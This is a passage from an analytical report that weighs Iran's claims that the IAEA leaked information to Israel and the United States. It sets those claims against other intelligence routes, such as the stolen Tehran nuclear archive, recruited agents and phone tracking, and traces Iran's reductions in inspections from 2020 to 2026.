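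Eslami was answering a question about Trump's threat to bomb another mountain site in Iran. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* adds that he accused Grossi of abusing an international organisation's authority. Neither account mentions a document, a date or any specific information. If Eslami meant the interviews and the Board reports, Grossi does share information with Iran's enemies, but the same information reaches anyone who follows the news. Eslami offered no evidence of a private channel to Israel or the United States.

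### How the information got out in each case

| Case | Who received it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential IAEA reports, 2004–2006 | Iran | Theft, possibly with help from an IAEA employee or a diplomat |
| Documents in the IAEA's finding of May 2025 | Iran | Probably theft; the agency did not explain how |
| Scientists' contact details, 2012 | Hackers, then the public | Theft |
| Board reports before their release | Journalists | Leak, most likely by member states |
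| Grossi's remarks about the surviving uranium, 2026 | The public | Official disclosure |
| Iranian letters and scientists' names, alleged in June 2025 | Israel, according to Iran | Alleged deliberate transfer; no supporting document published |
| Information from Grossi, alleged in November 2026 | Iran's enemies, according to Eslami | Alleged deliberate transfer; no evidence offered |

The list of known thefts is probably incomplete. The 2012 hackers announced their theft, but intelligence services normally keep theirs secret. Iran's use of the IAEA's reports became public about 16 years later, and only because Israel had stolen the archive that contained them. If Israel had broken into the agency's files in the same period, there might be no public trace of it today. Iran's secrets would then have reached Israel through Vienna, as Iran claims, but without the IAEA handing them over.

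## How attackers could find their targets without the IAEA

Israel had many other ways to learn about Iran's nuclear programme. It stole documents in Tehran, recruited Iranians, hacked phones and studied satellite images. Much of the evidence comes from Israeli officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and who had reason to boast about their own agents and to hide any source they had at the IAEA. But Iranian officials have confirmed some of the most important details, even though these embarrass their own security services.

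### The archive in the Tehran warehouse

According to Israeli security sources in JNS's *How the Mossad stole Iran’s nuclear playbook*, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, noticed in January 2016 that Iranian defence ministry staff were collecting documents from around the country and moving them to a warehouse in southern Tehran. Two years later, Mossad agents broke in. ProPublica, which interviewed ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials, reported that the warehouse was unguarded. The agents cut open the safes, loaded more than 1,000 pounds (450 kg) of material onto two trucks and drove it to Azerbaijan.

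Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft on 30 April 2018. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the stolen material included about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated was a fifth of the archive. The researchers, from Harvard's Belfer Center, were briefed in Israel in January 2019. They saw only selected documents and had no Persian speakers or authentication experts with them, so they could not be certain that the material was genuine. They still found it convincing because it was detailed and fitted the public record well. Iran called the idea that it would leave such secrets in a random warehouse "laughably absurd", but inspectors later found uranium at places the documents pointed to.

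The archive was useful to an attacker mainly for the names and places it contained. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues describe one site that had belonged to Iran's warhead project. Israeli officials told one of them that Israel had learned this only from the archive. The IAEA had not known either, so nobody could have learned it from the agency. In October 2024 Israel bombed a building called Taleghan 2 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* says the archive had revealed new details of past weapons work there. The IAEA had also asked Iran about the Taleghan buildings, but Iran had not answered.

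The archive's documents also mostly end in the mid-2000s, so Israel could not have used them to learn where a scientist slept in 2025 or which machines were in a particular hall.

Iran's copies of confidential IAEA reports were in the archive too. One set that Iran acquired was 114 pages long and described uranium conversion work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran nuclear files Mossad seized in 2018 included stolen IAEA records*. Israel therefore acquired secret IAEA documents about Iran by taking them from an Iranian warehouse, so finding one of these papers in an Israeli file would not prove that the IAEA leaked it.

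### Agents, phones and false messages

The Israeli officials told ProPublica that the Mossad began relying much more on Iranians and citizens of other countries about 15 years ago. It offered them money, university places abroad and medical treatment for relatives. The officials said that about 70 of these recruits attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers in the first hours of the June 2025 war. Israeli hackers also sent Iran's military leaders a false message that summoned them to a bunker, which Israel then bombed.

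Some of these methods resemble what Iran accuses inspectors of. Mossad veterans told ProPublica that agents once walked around Natanz in double-soled shoes that picked up dust and soil for testing. This is close to the claim about microchips in inspectors' shoes. But the article says the agents were probably Israelis posing as Europeans who installed or serviced equipment, not as inspectors.

Israel had been tracking Iran's senior nuclear scientists since the end of 2022, according to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*. From late 2024, a team went through the files of every Iranian nuclear scientist it knew of. It drew up a list of 400 names, then cut it to 100, mainly using the stolen archive. Officials told ProPublica that the Mossad's files included the positions of 11 scientists' bedrooms, and that Israeli aircraft fired missiles at those coordinates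 on 13 June and killed all 11.

Phone tracking is the best-supported part of the story because The New York Times spoke to people on both sides: nine Israeli military and intelligence officials, five senior Iranian officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guards. Many senior Iranians had stopped carrying phones, but their guards and drivers had not, and some guards were posting on social media. Israel tracked these phones to find scientists including Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani.

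On 16 June 2025 Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet (30 metres) underground. The president and other officials arrived in separate cars without phones, but Israel dropped six bombs on the entrances soon after the meeting began. Iranian officials concluded that Israel had hacked the phones of the guards waiting outside. The IAEA has no information about such meetings, so the attack shows that Israel could find closely guarded people without the agency's data.

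Ahmad Vahidi, the new head of the Revolutionary Guards, said that Israel got most of its intelligence from "technology, satellites and electronic data". He may have preferred to blame technology rather than traitors among his own men. In August 2025, Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, for allegedly spying for Israel and helping it kill a colleague. Iranian spying verdicts are hard to check, but if this one is right, Israel had an informant inside the nuclear programme.

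*How A Secret Atomic Workshop In Iran Went Up In Flames*, by Kazemi, draws on dozens of Iranian judicial documents. It reports that a man and eight others set fire to an AEOI workshop in the Shadabad area of Tehran in July 2020, and that the suspects had received about $10,000. The Iranian government, which blamed Israel, had kept the fire secret.

### What IAEA files could add for each kind of target

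A large, known plant is easy to find. According to ProPublica, the Mossad discovered Natanz in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which revealed the plant two years later. Anyone can now buy satellite images of it. Daily Sabah's *Iran confirms US-Israeli strikes targeted its Natanz nuclear site* (2026) reported that the United States and Israel had bombed the plant again that year. They did not need the IAEA to locate it, but the agency's design information could have helped them choose what to hit inside, such as a control room.

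Layout information would be much more valuable for attacking an underground hall. A satellite can photograph the entrance to a tunnel but not the layout behind it, and a bomb that explodes in solid rock a few metres from the machines may do little damage. Fordow is the best test of whether an attacker could manage without the IAEA's drawings.

The United States, Britain and France publicly revealed Fordow in 2009, and inspectors first visited soon afterwards. By then, the Mossad and American and British intelligence had already tracked movements in and out of the mountain. KVIA reports that publicly available satellite images from 2004 also show two white square structures where the tunnel entrances now are.

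The stolen archive then gave outsiders a floor plan. In *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, published on 1 May 2018, the day after Netanyahu's announcement, Albright and Pabian (2018) laid a drawing from the archive over a picture of the mountain. The drawing matched the entrances and the layout they expected. In PBS News Hour's *Analyzing Iran nuclear damage with former arms inspector* (2025), Albright explained how his institute had found a ventilation shaft. The researchers lined up the floor plan with the tunnel entrances, noted where the ventilation system should be, and searched old satellite images until they saw Iran building the shaft and covering it up. Another group of private analysts made a three-dimensional model of the plant from the archive and public material, according to The Algemeiner's *Intelligence Website Releses 3D Reconstructed Images of Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Facility*.

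The American military had been working on the same problem for longer. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the preparations in a briefing on 26 June 2025, transcribed in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). The agency studies deeply buried targets for the Pentagon. In 2009 one of its officers saw photographs and classified intelligence about a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and a colleague spent more than 15 years studying the rock, the material Iran dug out, the ventilation and the electrical systems. They realised that the United States had no bomb that could destroy the plant, and they worked with industry to develop the 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) GBU-57.

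American bombers dropped six of these bombs at each of two points above Fordow, aiming for the ventilation shafts. The first bomb had to break the concrete cover, and the next four had to fall down the shaft and explode inside. The sixth was a spare in case another failed. Each bomb had its own fuse setting, because a longer delay lets a bomb travel deeper before it explodes.

An accurate, recent drawing of the hall would help planners choose those settings. The archive's drawings showed what Iran planned in the early 2000s, while inspectors knew what it had built and where the centrifuges were. Caine did not list IAEA information among the planners' sources, but he would have been very unlikely to mention it in public even if they had used it.

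Caine said that Iran had covered the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack and that the United States knew the dimensions of the covers. The agency received no updated design information from Iran after 13 June, according to Iran International, and its inspectors could no longer visit Fordow, so the Americans must have measured the covers some other way, probably from above. If they could do that, they may not have needed much help from the agency with the shafts themselves.

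Iran's charge is harder to dismiss for centrifuge workshops, which can look like any other factory. Knowing which building to watch is therefore valuable, and the IAEA had that information. In June 2025 Israel hit a workshop in Isfahan, the third it had attacked in about a week. Grossi said "We know this facility well", and the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) adds that the agency had once had cameras there.

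The agency's knowledge of the workshops was several years out of date by then, and an employee or supplier could have given Israel the addresses. The fire at Shadabad shows that saboteurs could reach an AEOI workshop with a few paid recruits. Iran could learn more by comparing the workshops it had declared to the agency with those Israel attacked. If Israel hit nearly all the declared workshops and none of the undeclared ones, that would be suspicious. If it hit declared and undeclared workshops equally often, it probably had a source of its own.

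Attackers would learn almost nothing about a person's home or daily routine from safeguards files. The agency might know that somebody worked at Natanz, but it has no reason to know where his driver's phone is.

### Eslami's claim about the fuel plant

On 16 November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, told a conference in Tehran that the first site the attackers hit in June was a plant that made fuel plates for the Tehran research reactor. He said that information about its location "was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025).

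Iran had announced the plant more than 14 years earlier. On 8 January 2011 Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's nuclear chief, said the country had completed a facility in Isfahan to make fuel plates and rods, as Dawn (2011) reported. That October he said a new plant for research reactor fuel plates would open within three months, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran HEU fuel plant ready by year end* (2011). Iran Watch's *Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant (FPFP)* (2022) says Iran declared the plant to the IAEA in 2012. If that is right, the press reported on the plant before Iran declared it.

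Information about the plant remained public afterwards. Crisis Group quotes an IAEA report that names the plant, places it in Isfahan and states that Iran had dissolved six scrap fuel plates there. Iran Watch's public profile from March 2022 places it within the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Centre, a large complex that other governments had known about for years.

Eslami may have meant the exact building or room. IPIS, the foreign ministry institute that hosted the conference, reported in *Eslami Warns IAEA Data Misuse Threatens Global Nuclear Security* (2025) that he said the attackers had bombed a laboratory "co-equipped with IAEA support". He argued that such precision required information shared under the agency's supervision. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran condemns IAEA silence on nuclear strikes* reports that he said they had targeted the only laboratory room Iran had developed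 with the agency.

This argument is weaker because the attackers hit much more of the Isfahan complex than one room. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025) reports that they damaged four buildings there on 13 June, including a chemical laboratory, a uranium conversion plant and a reactor fuel plant, and later struck six more. An air force that attacks ten buildings at one complex may be destroying whatever looks important. People outside the agency also knew about the room, because the AEOI's staff worked there and somebody had to build and equip it.

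It is also doubtful that the plant was the first target. In *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, Grossi told the Security Council on 13 June that Iran had at first reported an attack only on Natanz, but was now also reporting attacks on Isfahan and Fordow, which "initially had not been part of military operation". Iran's early reports to the agency may have been wrong in the confusion of the first hours, but they do not support Eslami's version.

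Eslami also said inspectors had planned to visit one of the sites on the morning of the attack. He may have meant the new enrichment plant in Isfahan, whose exact location the agency did not know. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the 12-Day* places the plant in tunnels under a mountain that the attackers heavily damaged. Israel had been planning its bombing campaign since mid-2024, although the timing looks suspicious.

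Iran International reports that Grossi has called the allegation that IAEA data enabled the attacks an "absurd narrative". Worrying that somebody might use such data for targeting is not absurd, but Eslami chose a poor example, since Iran itself had publicised the plant.

### What attackers can learn from published reports

Abbasi-Davani's complaint that IAEA reports help saboteurs assess their attacks applies best to Stuxnet. A saboteur who releases a computer worm into an underground plant cannot easily tell whether it worked. At the time, the agency counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months and reported the totals to its members. Anyone who compared successive reports could see whether Iran had shut down or removed machines.

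In mid-2010 Iran had 8,428 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant, and 3,936 of them were enriching uranium, according to Nikou. Iran connected these centrifuges in cascades of 164, so 24 complete cascades were working. Iran was still installing some of the other 4,492 machines and had not started others, so an idle machine was not necessarily broken. To estimate damage from sabotage, an analyst would have to look for a sudden fall in the number of machines and then rule out ordinary breakdowns and planned maintenance.

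In December 2010, Albright's institute used the agency's reports to estimate that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The attackers could make the same estimate more accurately because they knew when they had released the worm and what they had designed it to do.

On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war, Grossi told the Security Council that Israel had destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, along with the electrical substation, the main power supply building and the back-up generators. He added that there was no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. This information would be useful to anyone deciding whether to bomb the hall.

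Grossi had good reasons to report on the damage. People living nearby needed to know whether radiation had escaped, and the Security Council was discussing the attack. Israel had its own ways to assess the damage. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* surveyed the main sites using commercial satellite images, and a government at war would have had better ones. The agency's first assessment was incomplete. Later that week, the IAEA found signs in satellite images that the attack had directly hit the underground halls, so a planner who relied on Grossi's statement would have underestimated the damage.

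The agency could make its public reports less useful to attackers by rounding the numbers or waiting longer to publish after an attack. The Board would then have less information when deciding whether Iran was hiding something.

### How far other sources weaken the charge

The table grades how likely it is that information from the IAEA helped attackers with each type of target.

| Type of target or task | Other sources | Did IAEA information help? |
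|---|---|---|
| Finding a large, known plant | Iranian announcements, satellite images, spies | Unlikely |
| Layout of an underground hall | The stolen archive, years of surveillance | Plausible but unproven |
| Finding a centrifuge workshop | Recruited agents, possibly employees or suppliers | Plausible but unproven |
| A scientist's home and routine | Guards' phones, agents | Unlikely |
| Finding the Isfahan fuel plate plant | Iranian announcements from 2011 onwards | Unlikely |
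| Estimating damage after an attack | Satellite images, intercepted messages | Documented for outside analysts using published reports; unproven for the attackers |

A successful attack is good evidence of a leak only if the attackers would probably have failed without one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the Americans had the agency's drawings of Fordow, and that they would have hit the shafts 95% of the time with the drawings and 90% of the time without them. Learning that they hit the shafts should then raise that 10% to only about 10.5%. If they would have succeeded just 10% of the time without the drawings, the same hit should raise it to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but the Americans' 15 years of preparation make the first case much more realistic than the second.

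The existence of other sources doesn't rule out a leak, though. Israel could have had information from the guards' phones, the archive and a spy at the IAEA in Vienna. Intelligence services like to confirm what they know from a second source, and a current IAEA drawing would have been a good check on a 20-year-old plan from the archive.

Iran might be able to find better evidence by looking for the attackers' mistakes. If a drawing it gave the agency contained a wrong measurement that was not in the AEOI's own copies or in the archive, and the bombs landed where that measurement wrongly placed the target, the attackers very probably had the agency's version. Iran knows what it gave the agency and where the bombs fell, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

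## How Iran cut back inspections between 2021 and June 2025

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh died on 27 November 2020. Two days later, Iran's parliament voted to speed up a bill restricting inspections. By 2 December, the bill had been approved by parliament and the Guardian Council, a panel of 12 jurists and scholars that can veto laws. By June 2025 the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, and Iran had stopped giving it early notice of new plants.

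### A bill older than the killing

Some lawmakers presented the bill as an answer to the killing. One, Nasrollah Pejmanfar, tweeted that it would "stop the surveillance of the IAEA spies", according to TRT World's *Iran parliament seeks end of IAEA inspections after scientist's killing* (2020). Financial Tribune's *Parliament Passes Motion for Removal of Sanctions* reported that members also issued a statement calling for restrictions on inspections as part of the best possible retaliation.

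But parliament had already voted on the bill on 2 November, 25 days before Fakhrizadeh died and the day before the American presidential election. Iran News' *Gearing up for 'strategic' measure to counter sanctions* describes two inspection clauses in that draft. One would have ended any access beyond the Additional Protocol within two months. The other would have made Iran stop applying the protocol if its banking relations with Europe and its oil sales had not recovered within three months. Even earlier, in June 2020, after the Board passed a resolution against Iran, 240 lawmakers signed a statement urging the government to stop applying the protocol, according to Iran News' *Lawmakers urge gov. to stop implementing Additional Protocol*.

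The killing sped up the bill and may have made it harsher, but it added little to the bill's support. On 2 November, before the killing, 196 of the 217 members present (90%) voted to treat the bill as urgent. On 29 November, after it, 232 of 246 (94%) voted to raise the bill to "double urgency". The November draft allowed three months before Iran would stop applying the protocol, and the version parliament passed allowed one. The Guardian Council then extended this to two, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says the killing "likely accelerated" the legislation, which fits these dates. Without the killing, parliament would probably have passed a similar law a little later.

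### The inspection clauses

In The Iran Primer's translation, Article 6 ordered the government to begin "suspending inspections beyond the Safeguards Agreement, including voluntary implementation of the Additional Protocol" after two months unless the other governments in the JCPOA met their commitments. The article lists what parliament wanted from them: normal banking relations, no barriers to exports, unrestricted oil sales, and the prompt return of the proceeds to Iran. Article 9 made it a crime to refuse to carry out the law. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill because he thought it would hurt diplomacy, but a day later his foreign minister promised to implement it.

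Neither article mentions leaks, and the law does not make inspections depend on better protection for confidential information. Its one precaution against attack is a note to Article 3 that requires the AEOI to follow the standards of the Passive Defense Organization, which works on protecting Iranian infrastructure, when deciding where to install new centrifuges. Parliament had evidently considered bombing and sabotage, but it did not address them in the inspection clauses.

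Iran explained the law in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Most of the note is about American sanctions and Europe's failure to make up for them. Iran called the law a "calibrated strategic reaction" and promised to reverse its measures if the other governments removed the sanctions. It also mentioned Fakhrizadeh's killing and the sabotage at Natanz, and complained that international organisations had stayed silent about both. It did not accuse the agency of leaking anything, although the note would have been a natural place to do so.

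### What stopped on 23 February 2021

The law entered into force on 25 December 2020, and its sixty-day deadline expired on 23 February 2021. A week earlier, Iran sent the agency a list of what it would stop doing.

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could no longer visit undeclared places at short notice. In the last quarter before Iran stopped, inspectors had visited every location in the country that they needed to see under the protocol, according to the IAEA.

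The monitoring that Iran had accepted under the JCPOA ended too. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow regularly, but no longer daily on request. They could no longer check the centrifuge workshops, uranium ore or heavy water. Heavy water is used in certain reactors and can help a country make plutonium. The agency had measured Iran's stock at 131.4 tonnes on 15 February 2021. After the cutoff, it had only satellite images, which showed that the production plant was still running.

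Finally, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires states to provide early design information on new plants. Iran listed the rule among its "voluntary transparency measures", but Grossi replied that it was a legal obligation that Iran could not suspend on its own. If Grossi was right, Iran went further than its parliament required, because Article 6 of the law covers only inspections that go beyond the safeguards agreement, and modified Code 3.1 is part of the arrangements for carrying out that agreement.

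### Recordings that nobody in Vienna could watch

Two days before the deadline, Grossi reached a temporary arrangement in Tehran with Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the AEOI. The agency's JCPOA cameras and instruments would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. The two sides kept the annex containing the details confidential. The AEOI said it would give the agency the data if sanctions were fully lifted within the three months and erase it otherwise, Davenport (2021) reported in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*. Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador, tweeted that without sanctions relief the data would be "destroyed by Tehran forever", according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian Lawmakers Criticize Tehran’s Deal With IAEA on Snap Inspections* (2021). Several prominent lawmakers still thought the deal was too generous and accused the government of "bypassing the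 law".

The arrangement protected Iran against leaks of the new recordings, because the agency did not have them. Even if Iran had handed them over a year later, an attacker who obtained them would have learned where machines had stood a year earlier, which is much less useful than knowing where they stood last week. Iran was not protected against leaks of everything inspectors learned, because they still visited the enrichment plants and the arrangement did not cover the cameras required by the safeguards agreement.

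The recordings would let the agency reconstruct the missing months later. If the JCPOA came back into force, Iran would declare how many rotor tubes and bellows it had made since February 2021, and inspectors could check this declaration against the workshop recordings. Grossi called the arrangement a "stop-gap measure" that kept the agency from "flying completely blind" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June*).

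In the meantime, the agency could not see what Iran was doing. If Iran had moved centrifuge parts to a secret plant in March, inspectors might not have found out until Iran released the recordings, perhaps years later. They also could not tell whether a camera had failed, and they depended on Iran's willingness to keep the data.

On 24 May 2021 Grossi and Salehi agreed to continue the arrangement for another month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it would not extend the arrangement further but would keep the existing data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran did not reply to Grossi's letters. The IAEA reported having only "informal indications" that its cameras were still recording. Iran let inspectors service the equipment again in September, except at Karaj.

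By November the arrangement had lasted about nine months. Grossi told the Board that the repeated extensions were becoming a "significant challenge" to the agency's ability to fill in the gap (IAEA, 2021). Iran's terms had not changed. In December a news outlet affiliated with the Supreme National Security Council wrote that the AEOI would keep the recordings until there was a final agreement on lifting sanctions (Nuclear Engineering International, 2021).

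### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Thirty members voted for it, and only Russia and China voted against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. Iran responded by complaining of "false and fabricated information" from Israel, referring to intelligence that Israel had given the agency rather than to any the agency had passed to Israel.

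In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the JCPOA monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras, an instrument at Natanz that measured enrichment continuously, and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. The next day, inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two centrifuge workshops in Isfahan, and stored them there under seal with their recordings. Grossi said that "forty-something" other cameras would stay in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

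The old recordings still existed, but a break in the record made them less useful. The IAEA told the Board that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. After that, it would need much stricter inspections to do so. Grossi warned that a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the JCPOA, but Iran did not reverse its decision in time.

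In March 2023, Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, by then head of the AEOI, issued a joint statement in which Iran offered to allow more monitoring voluntarily. Inspectors put cameras back in workshops in Isfahan in May, but little else followed. In September, Iran removed some of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Two years later, the IAEA still gave February 2021 as the last time it had verified centrifuge manufacturing.

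### What the agency still knew in June 2025

The agency reported in May 2025 that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It could count the centrifuges installed at the three declared enrichment plants, but not any that Iran might have put in storage or elsewhere.

Even a small error in the centrifuge count could matter. At Fordow, a pair of connected cascades with up to 350 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, fed with uranium already enriched to 20%, accounted for most of the plant's rise in output to more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month. That many centrifuges would be less than 2% of the more than 20,000 at Iran's declared plants. If Iran had made and hidden 350 extra machines, the agency would have had no reliable production record to compare with its count.

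Iran would also have needed uranium for any secret centrifuges. Inspectors were closely tracking the enriched uranium at the declared plants and would probably have noticed if Iran had taken a large amount. Iran could instead have used natural uranium from its mines, which the agency no longer tracked, but it would then have needed many more centrifuges and a secret plant to turn the ore into gas. The remaining inspections therefore made a secret programme harder but could not rule one out.

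The agency still knew the declared plants in detail. It had checked all 432.3 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 60% that Fordow had produced since November 2022. It relied on Iran's own estimates for a small share of the total enriched uranium stock, because some of the material was inside the machines on any given day. Inspectors last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, according to the IAEA. Since February 2025, Iran had also been helping them apply stricter checks at the fuel plate plant in Isfahan.

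The other large gap in the agency's knowledge concerned new sites. On 12 June 2025, the day before the war, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It said the design questionnaire was ready for inspectors to examine at the plant, so the project was probably well advanced. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to report the plant when it decided to build it.

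### Protection or leverage

Iran may have cut inspections mainly to protect its scientists and nuclear sites, or to pressure governments that had imposed sanctions or criticised it at the IAEA Board. The table lists its decisions on inspections alongside the events just before them.

| Event | What Iran did about inspections |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2020: explosion at Natanz | No general cut; it issued a joint statement with the agency on 26 August |
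| 27 November 2020: killing of Fakhrizadeh | Sped up a bill that parliament was already considering |
| 21 February 2021: sanctions still in place as the law's deadline approached | Confirmed that it would end the extra inspections two days later, but let cameras keep recording |
| 11 April 2021: explosion at Natanz | Kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a limited period and brought in stricter searches |
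| 23 June 2021: attack at Karaj | Took down the four cameras there and kept inspectors out of the workshop |
| 8 June 2022: Board resolution | Began removing 27 cameras from sites around the country |
| September 2023: dispute with the United States, France, Germany and Britain | Removed experienced inspectors |

After attacks, Iran mostly restricted inspections at the site that had been hit. It made broad cuts when sanctions relief did not arrive or when other governments censured it. Even after the explosion at Natanz in the summer of 2020, a serious act of sabotage, the agency reported in November that it had seen no change in Iran's cooperation.

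The terms of the sealed-data arrangement also suggest that Iran wanted leverage. It offered to give the agency every recording in return for sanctions relief. A government that believed such recordings helped its enemies kill people and destroy workshops should have been reluctant to trade them, even if old footage is less dangerous than new. Removing the 27 cameras in 2022 then did little to prevent leaks, since their recordings were already staying in Iran. Iran left in place the cameras whose recordings it had no arrangement to withhold, although the safeguards agreement required it to keep those cameras.

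The argument that Iran was protecting itself is stronger for its decision to stop applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Iran could then build a workshop or a plant without telling the agency where it was. That would have had real security value if the agency was leaking information, and some value even if Iran only feared leaks. But Iran did not consistently withhold locations. In 2022 it told the agency about its new centrifuge workshop in Isfahan.

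The timing of the cuts does not fully establish the motive for them. Officials who sincerely suspected the agency might still have waited for a Board resolution so they could present the cut as a response to it. Politicians in Tehran also had different aims. Rouhani was trying to keep open a way back to the JCPOA, while Pejmanfar was calling the inspectors spies.

The suspicion's main effect was probably to make the cuts hard to undo. Rouhani's government was accused of breaking the law merely for letting cameras record footage that the agency could not see. When the first three months ran out, the parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, announced that the agency would have no access to the data, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Releasing some of the recordings as a goodwill gesture would have been difficult in that atmosphere. Iran therefore kept them while the sanctions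 talks dragged on, and then removed the cameras. Removing the cameras made the recordings much less valuable to the agency and so less useful to Iran as something to trade.

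## Suspended cooperation since the June 2025 strikes

At the start of June 2025, inspectors still had access to Iran's declared nuclear plants. Between the end of February and mid-November 2026, they entered only one of them, the Bushehr power station. Iran gave several reasons for keeping inspectors out, and the ones it emphasized changed as the attacks continued.

### The Board's finding and the attack the next day

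On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The main dispute was about uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of failing to explain the particles credibly. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which is a weaker claim than saying Iran had diverted some. The Board was supposed to report the finding to the UN Security Council but delayed doing so to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

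Israel attacked the next morning, and the United States bombed three facilities on 22 June. The IAEA later concluded that the attacks had affected eight declared facilities, seven of which contained nuclear material, and had left 13 others undamaged.

Iranian officials described the finding as a pretext for the war. In late June the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Grossi of directly helping to bring about both the resolution and the bombing. This charge does not depend on a leak, because the resolution was public. The finding probably made the attack easier to justify, since Israel could cite a recent finding by an international body, but there is little reason to think the attack depended on it. Netanyahu has said that in November 2024, seven months before the finding, he ordered preparations for an attack, and the resolution contained no call for force.

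### The July 2025 law

The agency stopped all inspections when the attacks began, and Iran agreed that this was necessary for safety. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors, and the last of them left on 4 July. Rahman (2026) writes in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* that Iran asked them to leave, but the IAEA's reports describe the withdrawal as the agency's own decision. So does *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution*, an unsigned paper that set out Iran's case before a Board vote in June 2026.

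Iran's parliament then wrote the pause into law. On 25 June it voted 221 to none, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. The suspension was to last until the Supreme National Security Council decided that Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists were safe and that other countries respected its right to enrich uranium. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation over security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The demand for scientists' safety was new; the December 2020 law had tied inspections to sanctions relief.

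Grossi answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it "under any circumstances". His argument was strong, because one party cannot change a treaty alone. In the letters the IAEA quotes, Iran calls normal inspections "legally untenable" but does not cite a clause that permits it to stop them.

On 14 August Iran sent the agency a draft of "a new Arrangement", according to the IAEA. Inspectors would have to request each visit to an undamaged facility "on a case by case basis". For damaged facilities, Iran would send a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would negotiate access only after that. The draft would have let Iran refuse inspections that the existing agreement obliged it to accept. Grossi replied the next day that inspections had to restart under the existing agreement, but he offered to adapt them to Iran's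 security concerns.

On 14 August, Iran objected to the two inspectors who had taken pages about Fordow to Vienna. The IAEA carried out its first inspections since the war at Bushehr on 27 and 28 August. Iran risked little by opening this site because it is an ordinary power station that runs on Russian fuel.

### The Cairo agreement and its end

On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. They did not publish it, but Grossi described it to the Board the next day in a statement released by the IAEA (2025). He said it covered every facility in Iran and provided for Iran to report on the bombed sites and the nuclear material in them. Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures", which in practice meant approval by the Supreme National Security Council.

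This wording let Grossi tell the Board that Iran's obligations were unchanged, and let Iran tell its parliament that the new law still applied. The agreement does not seem to have set a firm date for the report on the bombed sites. The IAEA wrote only that Iran would provide it "at the earliest possible time".

Almost immediately after the agreement, on 10 and 11 September, the agency notified Iran of inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first let inspectors into only the Tehran research reactor. It allowed them into other facilities in Tehran later in the autumn. On 11 November Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on the council's decision, and pointed out that the agency had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August.

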